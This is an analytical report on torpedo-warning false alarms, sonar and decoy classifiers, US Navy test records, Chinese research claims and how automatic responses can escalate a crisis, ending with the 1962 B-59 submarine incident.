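In a crisis, the fleet might expect 0.1 attacks a month, or one attack in every ten months of crisis. That gives 0.09 real alarms a month and 14.4 false ones, so an alarm has about a 0.6% chance of being real. In a war with ten expected attacks a month, there are nine real alarms and the same 14.4 false ones, so the chance is about 38%, even though the equipment and the sound on the headphones may be identical.

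The crisis figure is small because an attack in any given ship-hour is very unlikely to begin with. The alarm multiplies the odds by about 900, but that only raises them from about one in 144,000 to about one in 160. An officer may find this hard to accept because the alarm is strong evidence.

The base rate is a judgement, since nobody can measure next month's attacks, but the crisis result does not depend on getting it exactly right. Even if the fleet should have expected one attack instead of 0.1, only 6% of alarms would be real. The larger risk is that a frightening intelligence report persuades everyone that they are already at war, as the mistaken alert did in the Gulf of Tonkin.

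Raising the threshold has limited benefit. The table also includes a hypothetical stricter setting, with a tenth as many false alarms and a 70% detection rate.

| Setting | False alarms in the month | Chance an alarm is real, crisis | Chance an alarm is real, war | Attacks missed in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 1,000 hours, 90% detection | 14.4 | 0.6% | 38% | 1 in 10 |
| One false alarm per 10,000 hours, 70% detection | 1.44 | 4.6% | 83% | 3 in 10 |

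The stricter setting makes wartime alarms much more believable, but two more ships come under attack without warning. In the crisis, an alarm is still almost certainly false. For an alarm to be as likely real as false at 90% detection, the false alarm rate would have to be one per 160,000 ship-hours, or one in 18 years of continuous listening on a single ship. No threshold setting is likely to achieve that. The navy's response to an alarm in a crisis therefore has to be acceptable even if the alarm is false, and turning away is easier to accept than firing.

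A navy can also use more than one threshold. A weak signal can appear on the operator's display, a stronger one can sound the alarm, and the software can require an even stronger one before it recommends a launch.

### More ships and more sensors

False alarms increase with the number of hours systems spend listening, whether or not anyone is planning an attack. Sending 40 ships instead of 20 doubles the expected false alarms to 28.8. If the expected number of attacks stays at 0.1, the chance that an alarm is real falls to 0.3%. A navy that reinforces during a crisis should therefore expect more alarms, and would be mistaken to read the increase as a sign that the other side is becoming more aggressive.

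False alarms seem rarer to the captain of one ship than to the commander of the fleet. The original fleet of 20 has a false alarm about every two days, but each ship averages only 0.72 in the month, so about half of them have none. When a captain does get an alarm, it is probably the first of the deployment and feels exceptional, while the fleet's staff may have logged six others in the past fortnight. The staff could easily tell captains how many alarms the rest of the fleet has had.

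A second sensor on each ship can help or hurt, depending on how the software combines the two. If either sensor can raise the alarm, and both perform alike, detection rises to 99% at best but false alarms double. If both must agree, detection falls to 81%, and false alarms become very rare as long as the sensors make their mistakes independently. Often they don't, because a fast motorboat can fool two sonars at once, and a crew that has just seen something on one display will look for it on the other.

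### How many quiet hours prove a rate

A maker may report that its system ran through a trial without a single false alarm. How much that proves depends on how long the trial lasted. If false alarms arrive at random at a true rate $F$, the chance of hearing none in $N$ hours is $e^{-FN}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $F$ gives the highest rate that the clean trial leaves plausible:

$$F_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

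To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one per 1,000 hours, the testers need 3,000 hours without a false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to more than 4,700 hours. A single ship would need 125 days of continuous listening to collect 3,000 hours. Twenty ships could do it in less than a week, but if they sail together they all hear the same merchant ships and whales, so their hours are not independent.

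Detection needs its own trials. To show 90% detection with the same confidence, the system must catch 29 test torpedoes in a row.

A system's false-alarm rate depends on where it operates, so test hours in one sea do not count fully for another. Suppose fast boats cause the false alarms, and ten times as many pass per hour in a strait as on the test range. Then 3,000 hours on the range without a false alarm include only as many boats as 300 hours in the strait, and testers can conclude only that the rate in the strait is below one per 100 hours. For the fleet of 20 ships, that could mean up to 144 false alarms in the month. Testers should therefore record what passed the ship, and in what conditions, as well as how long they listened.

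A software update also makes the hours logged before it less useful for estimating the false alarm rate. Engineers can partly make up for this by playing old recordings through the new version and seeing where it gives an alarm, but this can't show how a crew would have reacted or what a new active sonar would have picked up.

### The American Torpedo Warning System, 2013 to 2018

The best public record of such testing is for the US Navy's Torpedo Warning System and its interceptor, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, reviewed both every year from 2013 to 2018, but during that time nobody established how often the warning system gave a false alarm.

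The Navy had sped up the work after the Cheonan sank. In March 2013 it fitted a prototype to the aircraft carrier USS George H. W. Bush, and DOT&E described five tests off Virginia that year. The tests totaled about 142 hours, less than a twentieth of the 3,000 needed for the rate in the example. In May a barge fired exercise torpedoes at the ship and the crew launched interceptors in response, which gave the system ten chances to raise an alert. A test in November added six more. Even if the system had raised an alert all 16 times, that would have shown only that its detection rate was at least about 83%, with 95% confidence.

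For the November test, the Navy also brought in civilian acoustics specialists to watch the displays and warn the crew, and detection improved. But the test area contained fewer things that could be mistaken for a torpedo than the waters where the carrier would operate, so DOT&E could not tell whether the specialists would also reduce false alerts. The test also let operators concentrate on torpedoes, which a crew on a long patrol cannot do. Safety rules required the test torpedoes to run deeper than most real ones would, so the test did not cover the water near the surface, where detection is harder.

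The Bush took the system to the Middle East in February 2014. A month later the Navy found a fault in the interceptor's safety and arming device that would have made it much less effective, and it could not safely fix the interceptors already at sea. In November the Navy tried a temporary version of the system on USS Theodore Roosevelt but completed only three of nine planned events, partly because of bad weather. DOT&E found that the Bush's deployment helped identify what caused false alerts, and it wanted the next tests to include torpedoes and those causes at the same time. This makes sense because software that filters out a noisy merchant ship may also filter out a torpedo that sounds similar.

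By fiscal 2015 DOT&E had concluded that the system had not been shown to be effective against realistic attacks. It credited most of the detection and alerting to the contractors watching the displays. The results therefore reflected the combined performance of the software and a highly trained specialist, and gave little indication of how an ordinary sailor or the software alone would have done. The active sonar had failed repeatedly, so the carriers deployed with only passive sonar.

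The Navy deployed the prototypes on working carriers, but crews rarely put the arrays in the water because of where the carriers were and what they were doing. An array in the water for half of a nine-month deployment would have collected more than 3,000 hours. Each array also went to a carrier soon after it was built, which left the contractor without a complete system to develop. DOT&E thought this early fielding had delayed the finished system by three to four years, and the Navy moved its target date from 2018 to 2022.

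The July 2016 tests off British Columbia were the most encouraging so far. The active sonar ran for 64 hours, and the tests showed that a group of interceptors could intercept a group of torpedoes. One aim was to measure false alerts, but according to DOT&E the testers did not include anything likely to cause one. The system also needed a trained operator to raise the alert by hand when the software raised it late or not at all. The test torpedoes may have been louder than most real ones in some conditions, which would have inflated the detection results.

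In the October 2017 tests the system raised no false alerts, but DOT&E noted that the waters around the range were largely clear of other ships. The active sonar ran for just over 45 hours. If the whole system ran for about that long, the absence of false alerts rules out only rates above one per 15 hours. At that rate, the 20 ships in the example would have about 960 false alarms a month.

The Navy had not accredited its test torpedoes as a match for any real threat. They were older American torpedoes and training targets, and nobody had measured how loud they were at the depths where torpedoes attack ships. By then the Navy had cut funding for further development.

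DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme after the Navy suspended it in September 2018. In its last assessment, DOT&E found the data insufficient to judge the system's effectiveness and called the significance of false alerts "unknown". The War Zone reported frequent false alarms and linked them to the presence of many other ships. These may be real, and the classified reports may contain a figure for them, but DOT&E's public reviews do not. The public reviews support the narrower but still serious criticism that the Navy sent the system to sea on several carriers without knowing its false-alarm rate.

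### The sonar on destroyers and cruisers

American destroyers and cruisers use a different system, the AN/SQQ-89A(V)15, which searches for submarines and also listens for torpedoes. In fiscal 2015 DOT&E found that the version then in service did not meet the Navy's standards for detecting torpedoes, even when the torpedoes were American exercise models. There were no data on how well it would detect foreign ones. The Navy also wanted the system to reduce false alerts, but DOT&E did not publish a false-alert rate.

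A year later the result was the same. DOT&E reported that the next software version was too far along to include the changes meant to improve torpedo detection, so the Navy put them off to the version after it. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E reported that the system met the standards against "a limited set of torpedoes", and that the Navy expected a later version to deal with the rest. How much progress this was depends on which torpedoes were in the set. By fiscal 2020 DOT&E was assessing a newer version, and its view had hardly changed.

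The towed array was these ships' main sensor for torpedo warnings, and it was often unavailable because repairs and spare parts took so long. Changing the alarm threshold could not solve this problem. A ship may log few alarms simply because its array is not working, so testers should leave out those hours when they measure the false alarm rate.

In September 2017 the Navy began developing a General Threat Torpedo, which was meant to make the tests more realistic by imitating the sound and tactics of foreign weapons. The project was to deliver a single prototype. DOT&E supported the idea but warned that the torpedoes would be useful in testing only if the Navy bought enough of them.

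### What replaced the system

The US Navy planned to remove the suspended Torpedo Warning System from its carriers by fiscal 2023, but evidently did not finish. Navy STP, which publicises technology from small firms, described the system in 2025 as "currently operational on multiple aircraft carriers", and the Navy's fiscal 2026 budget includes money to maintain it on two. The budget line for torpedo defence fell from $83 million in 2014 to less than $500,000 in 2023, and the request for 2026 is $11.8 million.

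The Navy is now building the warning technology into the AN/SLQ-25E Nixie, a decoy that ships already tow. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Sets Sights on Fleet-Wide Anti-Torpedo Weapon Rollout in Coming Years* describes an upgrade that will classify contacts partly by how they move and pass targets to a new interceptor, the Mk 58 Compact Rapid Attack Weapon. Using movement should help rule out some false alarms, since few merchant ships move like a torpedo. The Navy wants the interceptor on more than 165 surface ships, with development continuing through fiscal 2030.

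Development of the interceptor is advancing faster than public evidence on the warning system is accumulating. Fabey (2026) reported in *Surface Navy 2026* that its maker, Raytheon, was shifting from prototypes to production. The Navy has asked for $89 million for the interceptor in fiscal 2027, up from $24 million the year before, according to ExecutiveBiz's *5 US Navy Submarine Programs Driving Undersea Warfare* (2026). That money is for submarine defence and also covers an anti-submarine role.

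Public information from 2024 to 2026 does not include a measured false-alarm rate for the new combination. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry for the AN/SQQ-89, although a July 2025 article in Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the Navy was still developing and buying the sonar. The old findings cannot prove that the new equipment has the same weaknesses. But before letting it launch anything automatically, a navy would need at least the test that DOT&E repeatedly requested, with realistic torpedoes in noisy water, and thousands of hours of ordinary sailing.

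### Signs of a badly set threshold

A commander does not need a test range to notice that a threshold is wrong. Several signs appear in the ship's own logs and habits:

- Crews mute the alarm, turn it down or acknowledge it within a second or two without looking at the display. This usually means that they have had too many false alarms, and punishing them for it will hide the problem.
- Operators regularly raise the alert before the software does, or catch torpedoes in exercises that the software missed. The threshold may be too high, or the software may be unable to recognise the sound.
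- Alarms come in clusters when the ship turns hard, speeds up or passes through a fishing fleet.
- The system has been silent for months, including during drills with exercise torpedoes. A broken sensor and a very high threshold both look like this.
- Two similar ships in the same waters have very different numbers of alarms, which suggests that someone has changed the settings on one of them.
- The threshold changed after a frightening incident, and nobody recorded who changed it or what it did to detection.
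- Officers can say how many false alarms there were but not how many hours the system was listening, so nobody can work out a rate.

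## Telling a submarine from a decoy, an animal or nothing

An alarm shows only that a sound stands out from the background, however well a navy sets its threshold. To work out what made the sound, navies increasingly start with a classifier, a program that assigns each contact to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "submarine", "merchant ship" or "decoy".

### From a sound to a label

Most recent classifiers turn sound into a picture. The software cuts a recording into clips of a few seconds and converts each one into a spectrogram, an image showing how loud each frequency is at each moment. Engineers train a neural network on clips with known labels, and it then computes a score for each class from the patterns in a new image. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, use the standard last step, a function called softmax, which converts the scores into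 probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability on the operator's screen, often labelled "confidence". Suppose a classifier with two classes, submarine and decoy, gives a contact a score of 2 for submarine and 0 for decoy. The screen shows "submarine, 88%".

Softmax uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of −3 and −5 also give 88%, even if both are low because the sound resembles neither class. The probabilities add up to 100% for any sound, including one absent from the network's training data.

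The 88% also depends on the mix of contacts in the training data. If engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of submarines and decoys, 88% may be accurate for that mix. If only one contact in 100 is a submarine, the same evidence supports a probability of about 7%.

Decoy rejection applies this method to a narrower choice, between a submarine and a decoy. The sonar, often the one in a torpedo's nose, has already picked up an echo that could be a submarine's, and the software checks finer details to judge which of the two produced it. This can keep a weapon from being wasted on a decoy, provided the contact is one or the other.

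### A Chinese torpedo study

In April 2025 engineers from the Chinese navy's armament department and China State Shipbuilding Corporation published a study of decoy rejection in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. They reported that their system told submarines from decoys with an average accuracy of 92.2%, according to *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI*, a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star.

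The system is for supercavitating torpedoes, which travel inside a bubble of vapour to reduce drag. The bubble's roar drowns out some echoes and distorts the rest. The team, led by Wu Yajun and Liu Liwen, had data from the navy's high-speed torpedo range but few examples of decoys in combat, so they simulated decoys using models of turbulence and collapsing bubbles. They generated many more examples with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other.

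Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Enhancement of Underwater High-Speed Vehicle Echo Signals*, explain how a pair of neural networks can produce false sonar echoes. One network, the generator, turns random noise into a false echo. The other, the discriminator, receives real and false echoes and estimates the probability that each is real. Engineers adjust one network while holding the other fixed, then swap, and repeat until the false echoes closely resemble the real ones. They can then add the false echoes to a classifier's training data.

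The 2025 team reported that accuracy on the most sophisticated decoys rose from 61.3% to more than 80%. The 2022 paper also gives a starting accuracy of 61.3%, but for "point targets", and reports a rise to 96.8% after synthetic echoes were added. One of its co-authors has the same name as a leader of the 2025 team. The identical starting figures suggest that the later study reused an old baseline. If so, the 61.3% may not describe the torpedoes China had in 2025.

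Synthetic decoys can fill gaps between known examples, but they are of little help in recognising a decoy whose design nobody has recorded or thought to simulate. The Star describes a test against range data and mentions no trial in other waters, no foreign submarine and no whales or merchant ships among the contacts. It also doesn't mention a torpedo using this software to choose its target during a run. The researchers note that the torpedo must make every decision without outside communication, so nobody could correct a wrong label after launch.

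### A Chinese submarine hunt in simulation

The other study appeared in August 2025 in *Electronics Optics & Control*. Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute designed a system to direct a whole submarine hunt. Chen, in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*, reports that it combines data from sonobuoys, underwater sensors and radar with the sea's temperature and saltiness. It turns the results into simple recommendations for the crew and adapts when a submarine zigzags or launches decoys, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025).

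In computer simulations, the system located its target about 95% of the time. Unlike the torpedo study's 92.2%, this figure measures how often the system found a submarine that was there. Neither news report gives the number of false alarms. A simulated ocean also contains only the sounds and currents its programmers put in.

Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert at the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by sorting data from many sensors. He thought a fully networked system was optimistic for now, because the underwater environment is complex and submarine designers keep improving too. DW also suggested that publishing such claims might be partly psychological warfare.

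In *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission, Erickson (2026) reports that Chinese naval experts believe they know far less about ocean conditions than the US Navy does. He calls this a major impediment to China's anti-submarine operations, especially far from China. It would directly weaken a system that relies on temperature and salinity. But Erickson also expects China's anti-submarine forces to improve over the next several years, and describes a growing network of seabed sensors, gliders and surveillance ships that could supply the missing data.

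### What 92.2% means for one contact

Suppose the fleet of 20 ships passes 1,000 contacts to a classifier during its 30 days on alert, or 50 per ship. The number of contacts is invented. Assume also that the classifier correctly labels 92.2% of real submarines and 92.2% of everything else, using the torpedo study's figure for both.

If 100 of 1,000 contacts are real submarines, the classifier labels 92 of them "real", along with 70 of the other 900 contacts, so a "real" label is right about 57% of the time. If only 10 of the 1,000 are submarines, it labels about nine of them "real", along with 77 other contacts, and the label is right about 11% of the time. The base rate affects these labels as it does alarms.

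| Real submarines among 1,000 contacts | Contacts labelled "real" | Chance a "real" label is right | Chance a "decoy" label is wrong and the contact is a submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 92% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 162 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 86 | 11% | 0.09% |

When submarines are rare, the classifier is much better at ruling them out than at confirming them. An officer could reasonably use it to decide which contacts to set aside, and still refuse to fire on the basis of a "real" label.

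The average may also hide unequal error rates, so a buyer needs separate figures for submarines and decoys. A classifier that recognises 99% of submarines and 85.4% of decoys averages 92.2%, and so does one with the two figures reversed. If one contact in 100 is a submarine and the rest are decoys, a "real" label from the first classifier is right 6% of the time, and one from the second is right 46% of the time.

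### Contacts that fit neither class

The table assumes that every contact is a submarine or a decoy, but in a crisis most contacts may be whales, fishing boats or merchant ships. A classifier with only two classes has to label each of these a submarine or a decoy.

A "decoy" label can cause alarm, because somebody must have launched the decoy, usually to protect a submarine. A crew that trusts the label will conclude that an enemy is nearby and has started to defend itself. If the classifier in the example labelled whales and merchant ships the way it labels decoys, with ten real submarines it would report about 913 decoys in the month, and the fleet's staff could easily mistake a busy shipping lane for a large submarine operation.

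Adding classes to a sonar classifier helps it identify the sounds those classes cover. Engineers can add whales and merchant ships, and they can record a ship's own rudder noise in hard turns, which probably fooled the crew of the USS Maddox in 1964. But they can't include every sound, and they are least likely to have recordings of a new foreign submarine or decoy.

### How accuracy falls with new ships and new waters

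*UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much classifiers depend on having been trained on clips of the same ships they are tested on. Developers often shuffle all their clips and set some aside for testing, so clips of one ship end up in both the training and the test data. The network can then score well by recognising that individual ship. Hashemi and colleagues kept each ship's clips together, either in training or in testing, and compared the results.

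Accuracy fell when the models were tested on ships that were not in their training data. It dropped from 71% to 59% on DeepShip, a public collection of recordings of cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs near Vancouver. On VTUAD, a smaller collection from the same area that includes background noise as a class, it dropped from 89% to 42%. The researchers' own collection is much larger, with about 2,460 hours of noise from 4,218 ships. On a balanced selection from it, their best model reached 67% on unfamiliar ships, compared with 83% when some ships appeared in both the training and test data.

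They also found that doubling the number of ships improved accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about one point for doubling the hours of sound. This is a problem for a navy, which can record its own few submarines for as long as it likes but has little chance of recording many foreign ones.

Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95% on DeepShip. Their version reached 99% on the training clips but only 62% on clips from recordings left out of training. They could not identify the cause because the original publication left out several details. In a separate comparison, a network with about 71 times as many adjustable values as a small one did worse on unfamiliar recordings, so a navy is unlikely to solve the problem just by buying a bigger model.

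Huang and colleagues trained several models on DeepShip and tested them on passenger ships from ShipsEar, a collection recorded in different waters. Standard networks scored 92 to 96% on DeepShip but only 53 to 70% on ShipsEar. A model first trained on 300,000 hours of human speech scored 99% on DeepShip. On ShipsEar, it scored 80% on five-second clips and 97% on whole recordings.

There were only 30 whole recordings, so 97% means 29 correct. All 30 were of passenger ships, so a model that called almost everything a passenger ship would also have scored well. Both the ships and the waters were new, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The result is still a good reason to try speech models on naval recordings.

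All these researchers worked with surface vessels, and navies have secret recordings that may support better classifiers. But much of a navy's data comes from exercises, where everyone knows a submarine is taking part and roughly where it is. The submarine is usually the navy's own or an ally's, and its captain follows safety rules that an opponent would ignore. A classifier can do very well on such data and still be unreliable at the start of a crisis.

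### Retraining a model during a patrol

One way to handle unfamiliar sounds is to add them to the model as soon as somebody hears them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* explains that a vessel's sound varies with the ocean, the vessel itself and the sensor, so a model can become outdated during a mission. Lockheed Martin says that staff can retrain SensorMAX in minutes, and lists four steps: capture, label, retrain and deploy. The list does not include testing, although the company may run checks that it does not mention.

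Labelling is the weak point in a crisis because staff may have no way to check their labels. After an exercise, they can ask the submarine's crew where they were. When the submarine is foreign, or may not exist, they have only their own judgement. If they label a whale "hostile submarine" and send out the update, every aircraft that receives it may start reporting similar whales as submarines. These reports will look like independent confirmation, although they all come from the same guess. The radar and sonar reports aboard the Maddox were probably misleading in the same way.

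The new label may also be based on a few minutes of sound recorded in one place. Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that a model could learn the quirks of that recording as well as those of the vessel. Training a network on a new sound can make it worse at recognising old ones, which the crew would discover only by retesting it on the old ones.

As a basic check, a computer could run the updated model on thousands of stored clips in minutes and compare its labels with those of the previous version. This would show whether the update had made the model worse at anything it already did well, but not whether the new label was true, because the stored clips contain nothing to compare it with.

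### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to handle a contact that fits no class is to label it "unknown", an approach researchers call open-set recognition. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), a paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, defines the goal as labelling known classes correctly and assigning everything else to "unknown". An ordinary classifier can't do this because its classes are fixed when training ends.

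For individual ships, the method is still immature. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) addresses how to match a contact to a previously recorded vessel, or report that it matches none. Its survey of earlier work found no shared public test for this that also keeps training and test data properly apart. An "unknown" label has a drawback even when it works, because some real submarines will receive it. If crews are ordered to treat every unknown contact as hostile, the label makes things worse.

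Abstention means the classifier gives no label when its confidence is too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that it abstains on a fifth of the 1,000 contacts, submarines and others alike, and that its error rate on the rest falls from 7.8% to 3%. With one submarine in 100 contacts, a "real" label is then right about 25% of the time instead of 11%. Operators have to examine the other 200 contacts themselves, which is only ten per ship in a month. That seems worthwhile, but abstention relies on the confidence score, so the classifier will still label a strange sound that scores 88%.

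A second kind of sensor can help identify unclear sonar contacts. Many merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, so a crew can check whether a known ship lies in the direction of a noise. This check is quick and easy, but a submarine might be in the same direction as the ship. An aircraft's magnetic sensor can help with a suspected submarine, but the aircraft has to fly there and pass close by.

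If a second sensor were also right 92.2% of the time and made its mistakes independently, a "real" result from both would raise the chance of a submarine from 11% to about 59%, again with one submarine in 100 contacts. However, only 85% of real submarines would get a "real" result from both sensors. As with alarms, the second sensor helps less if the same object can fool both.

A navy can deal with hasty updates by freezing the software during a crisis and letting only a tested version influence any response. Crews may then go for days without help in recognising a new submarine or decoy. The navy could reduce this problem by running the updated model alongside the frozen one and marking its labels as provisional. Crews would get some help with an opponent's new decoy while staff checked the update for errors. Each label should show which version produced it, because two helicopters with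 different versions may disagree about the same sound.

### When a better classifier would reduce mistakes

The case for improving classifiers is strong. Operators get tired, and they hear what they expect to hear, as Maddox's crew did after a warning of an imminent attack. An intelligence alert changes a classifier's output only if somebody feeds it in. Better classifiers could also reduce the errors in the worked example. If one contact in 100 were a submarine, a "real" label would be right half the time at 99% accuracy for both kinds of contact, and 91% of the time at 99.9%. The Swedish hunts might have been shorter if the navy had been able to recognise herring and mink.

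To show such an improvement, a navy would have to compare crews with and without the classifier on the same recordings. These should include whales, merchant ships and decoys as well as submarines, and many should contain nothing of interest. The navy should also give some crews a false warning of attack beforehand, to find out whether the classifier helps them resist the warning or whether they accept the labels that fit it.

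A classifier should be tested on vessels and waters that are new to it. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026) tests on DeepShip recordings made later than the training data, a useful further precaution because a navy will always use its classifier on future sounds. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), a study of underwater communication signals, tests changes in noise level, surroundings and signal settings separately from the move from simulation to real sea trials. Testers of a naval classifier could do much the same, which would help them find the cause of a poor result.

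The test would need about 300 harmless contacts. If the classifier labelled none of them "submarine", that would show, with 95% confidence, that it wrongly gives that label to fewer than 1% of such contacts. The contacts should come from different ships and animals, because 300 recordings of the same whale would show very little about how the classifier handles other contacts.

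## How an automatic response can look like an attack

Some false alarms will get through however well a navy tests its alarms and classifiers, and other crews are listening when the ship responds. A decoy or a sonar ping is harmless, but a submarine crew a few kilometres away has to work out from the sound alone what the ship has done, and may feel it has only seconds to do so.

### One false alarm, heard from both sides

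In this invented encounter, a frigate is sailing east during a crisis between two states that are not at war. A submarine from the other state's navy is watching quietly, 8 km away on bearing 120, and the frigate's crew does not know it is there. Both vessels have their torpedo defences set to respond without crew approval.

A fast motorboat passes on bearing 060. The frigate's towed array cannot distinguish left from right, so the sound could equally be coming from 120. Each crew hears what the other did about 5.3 seconds late, because sound takes that long to travel 8 km.

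| Second | On the frigate | On the submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software labels the motorboat a torpedo, on bearing 060 or 120, and sounds the alarm | The crew hears a warship and a motorboat |
| 3 | The system launches two decoys and sends a ping | Nothing has changed yet |
| 6 | The decoys hit the water and start transmitting | Nothing has changed yet |
| 8 | The ship begins a hard turn | The ping arrives |
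| 11 | The crew waits for an echo | Two splashes arrive, followed by a loud, high-pitched noise |
| 13 | The crew is still waiting | Software with no class for this kind of decoy labels the noise a torpedo |
| 14 | An echo returns from bearing 120, from something the size of a submarine | The system launches a decoy and answers the pings with counter-pulses, and the captain orders full speed |
| 19 | A burst of noise arrives from bearing 120 | The captain orders the crew to get a torpedo ready |
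| 21 | Software reports a second torpedo, and the system launches more decoys | The crew waits to hear whether the ship's "torpedo" is closing |

By second 21, the officer on the frigate and the submarine's captain could each honestly report that the other side had fired first. The officer has a torpedo alarm, an echo from a submarine and a burst of noise from the same direction. The captain has heard a warship ping, drop two objects into the water and turn hard.

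The encounter starts as accidental escalation because nobody ordered a response to a motorboat. It becomes inadvertent escalation when the captain's deliberate evasion sounds like an attack to the frigate's crew.

The frigate did not need to respond so quickly, because a 50-knot torpedo takes more than five minutes to travel 8 km. Designers have to plan for worse cases, such as a torpedo first heard at 2 km, which would arrive in under 80 seconds. But a system that always responds in three seconds treats every alarm as the worst case.

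### The loop in numbers

The 20 ships on alert for 30 days can expect 14.4 false alarms. Suppose that in 5% of them a foreign submarine is close enough to hear the ship's response, that the response triggers the submarine's defences 30% of the time, and that the submarine's response triggers the ship's defences again 50% of the time. These figures are also invented. The expected number of full loops in the month is

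$$14.4 \times 0.05 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.108$$

or about one in nine months of crisis. A full loop is not yet a battle. If crews answered the second alarm with counterfire one time in ten, the fleet would fire at a submarine that had not attacked it about once in eight years of crisis.

If quieter responses cut the 30% to 2%, the expected number falls to 0.0072, or less than one loop every eleven years. The stricter alarm threshold in the earlier example would reduce it almost as much, to 0.0108, but the system would miss more real torpedoes. A quieter response does not affect detection but may protect the ship less well, which a navy has to weigh when it sets its response limits.

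Sending more forces increases the number of loops faster than it increases false alarms. If both navies double their forces, the ships have twice as many false alarms, and each one is roughly twice as likely to happen with a submarine nearby. The expected number of loops then quadruples to about 0.43.

The officer on the frigate also has to judge how much the submarine's noise proves. In the crisis example, the odds that an alarm was real were about 1 to 160. Suppose that an attacking submarine would make such a noise 90% of the time. After a false alarm, the frigate would hear it only if a submarine was nearby and the decoys set off its defences, which happens $0.05 \times 0.30$, or 1.5%, of the time. The odds of a real attack are now

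$$\frac{1}{160} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05 \times 0.30} = \frac{60}{160}$$

which is a chance of about 27%. The noise has made an attack much more likely than before, but it is still more likely that the frigate has frightened a submarine. With the quieter response, which sets off the submarine only 2% of the time, the same noise would raise the chance of an attack to about 85%. So a quieter response makes loops rarer and also makes the noise a more reliable sign of an attack.

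No navy has published measurements of these inputs. The false-alarm rate is the easiest to measure. The 5% is harder to measure because the ship's navy does not know where the foreign submarines were, and the submarine's navy does not know which of the ship's alarms were false. A navy could estimate the 30% and the 50% using its own submarines, but a foreign crew and its software may respond differently.

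If each of those two probabilities could be anywhere from 1% to 90%, the expected number of loops in the month ranges from 0.00007 to 0.58. That range is too wide for forecasting how often loops will happen, but the calculation is still useful for comparing two ways of responding.

### B-59 and the signalling charges

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 could have mistaken American destroyers' signalling charges for an attack. This is the best-known real case, although it involved no automatic defences.

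American documents from the time show that the destroyers were trying to signal. On 23 October a US admiral told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that practice depth charges would be the most effective signal, according to a chronology by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. The next day, in *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24* (1962), the U.S. State Department asked its embassy to give the Soviet government the procedure, which called for "four or five harmless explosive sound signals".

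Burr and Blanton (2002) explain in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the charges were the size of hand grenades and that the American ships had orders not to attack. Officers of the destroyer Beale recorded in the deck log that they had tracked the submarine and dropped practice charges, and that it had surfaced that evening.

A report on aircraft operations against B-59, listed among the National Security Archive's documents (2022), describes roughly half of the loop. After signalling charges exploded on 27 October, American sonar operators heard hatches slamming shut, "leaving no doubt that we had a submarine contact". The Americans had probably caused the noise themselves. They were right that a submarine was there, but they could not have learned its captain's intentions from the sound of the hatches.

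In December 1962 the Soviet submarine commanders drafted a report for Moscow that did not mention any incident on B-59. They did write that a torpedo had been fired at another of the submarines, B-36, and had missed. The Americans had orders not to attack, so B-36's crew may have mistaken some other sound for a torpedo.

Accounts of what happened on board B-59 are later recollections, and they disagree. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, placed the critical moment under water. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, which a Russian researcher published in 2002, compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. In Orlov's account, the battery was almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started and ordered an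 officer to prepare the submarine's nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down, consulted two other officers and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said the incident happened after B-59 had surfaced. In a 2012 interview quoted by the National Security Archive, he said that American aircraft had startled Savitsky, who called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

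Unlike Ketov and Orlov, Arkhipov was on the conning tower. In a 1997 talk (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*), he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with blinding searchlights and firing their cannon past the submarine. He did not mention a nuclear order. The captain's instructions allowed him to use conventional weapons against an armed attack, so he had to decide whether the cannon fire was one. Arkhipov thought that a captain could easily have dived by reflex, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at it or beside it.

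There is better evidence for the crew's alarm than for the nuclear order. Burr and Blanton call Orlov's account of the order controversial and report that the other submarine commanders did not believe it. According to the National Security Archive, Captain John Peterson, who had taken part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the submariners. Arkhipov also said that the submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed the crisis through fragments of American radio broadcasts, so telling Moscow what the charges meant did not ensure that the crews knew.

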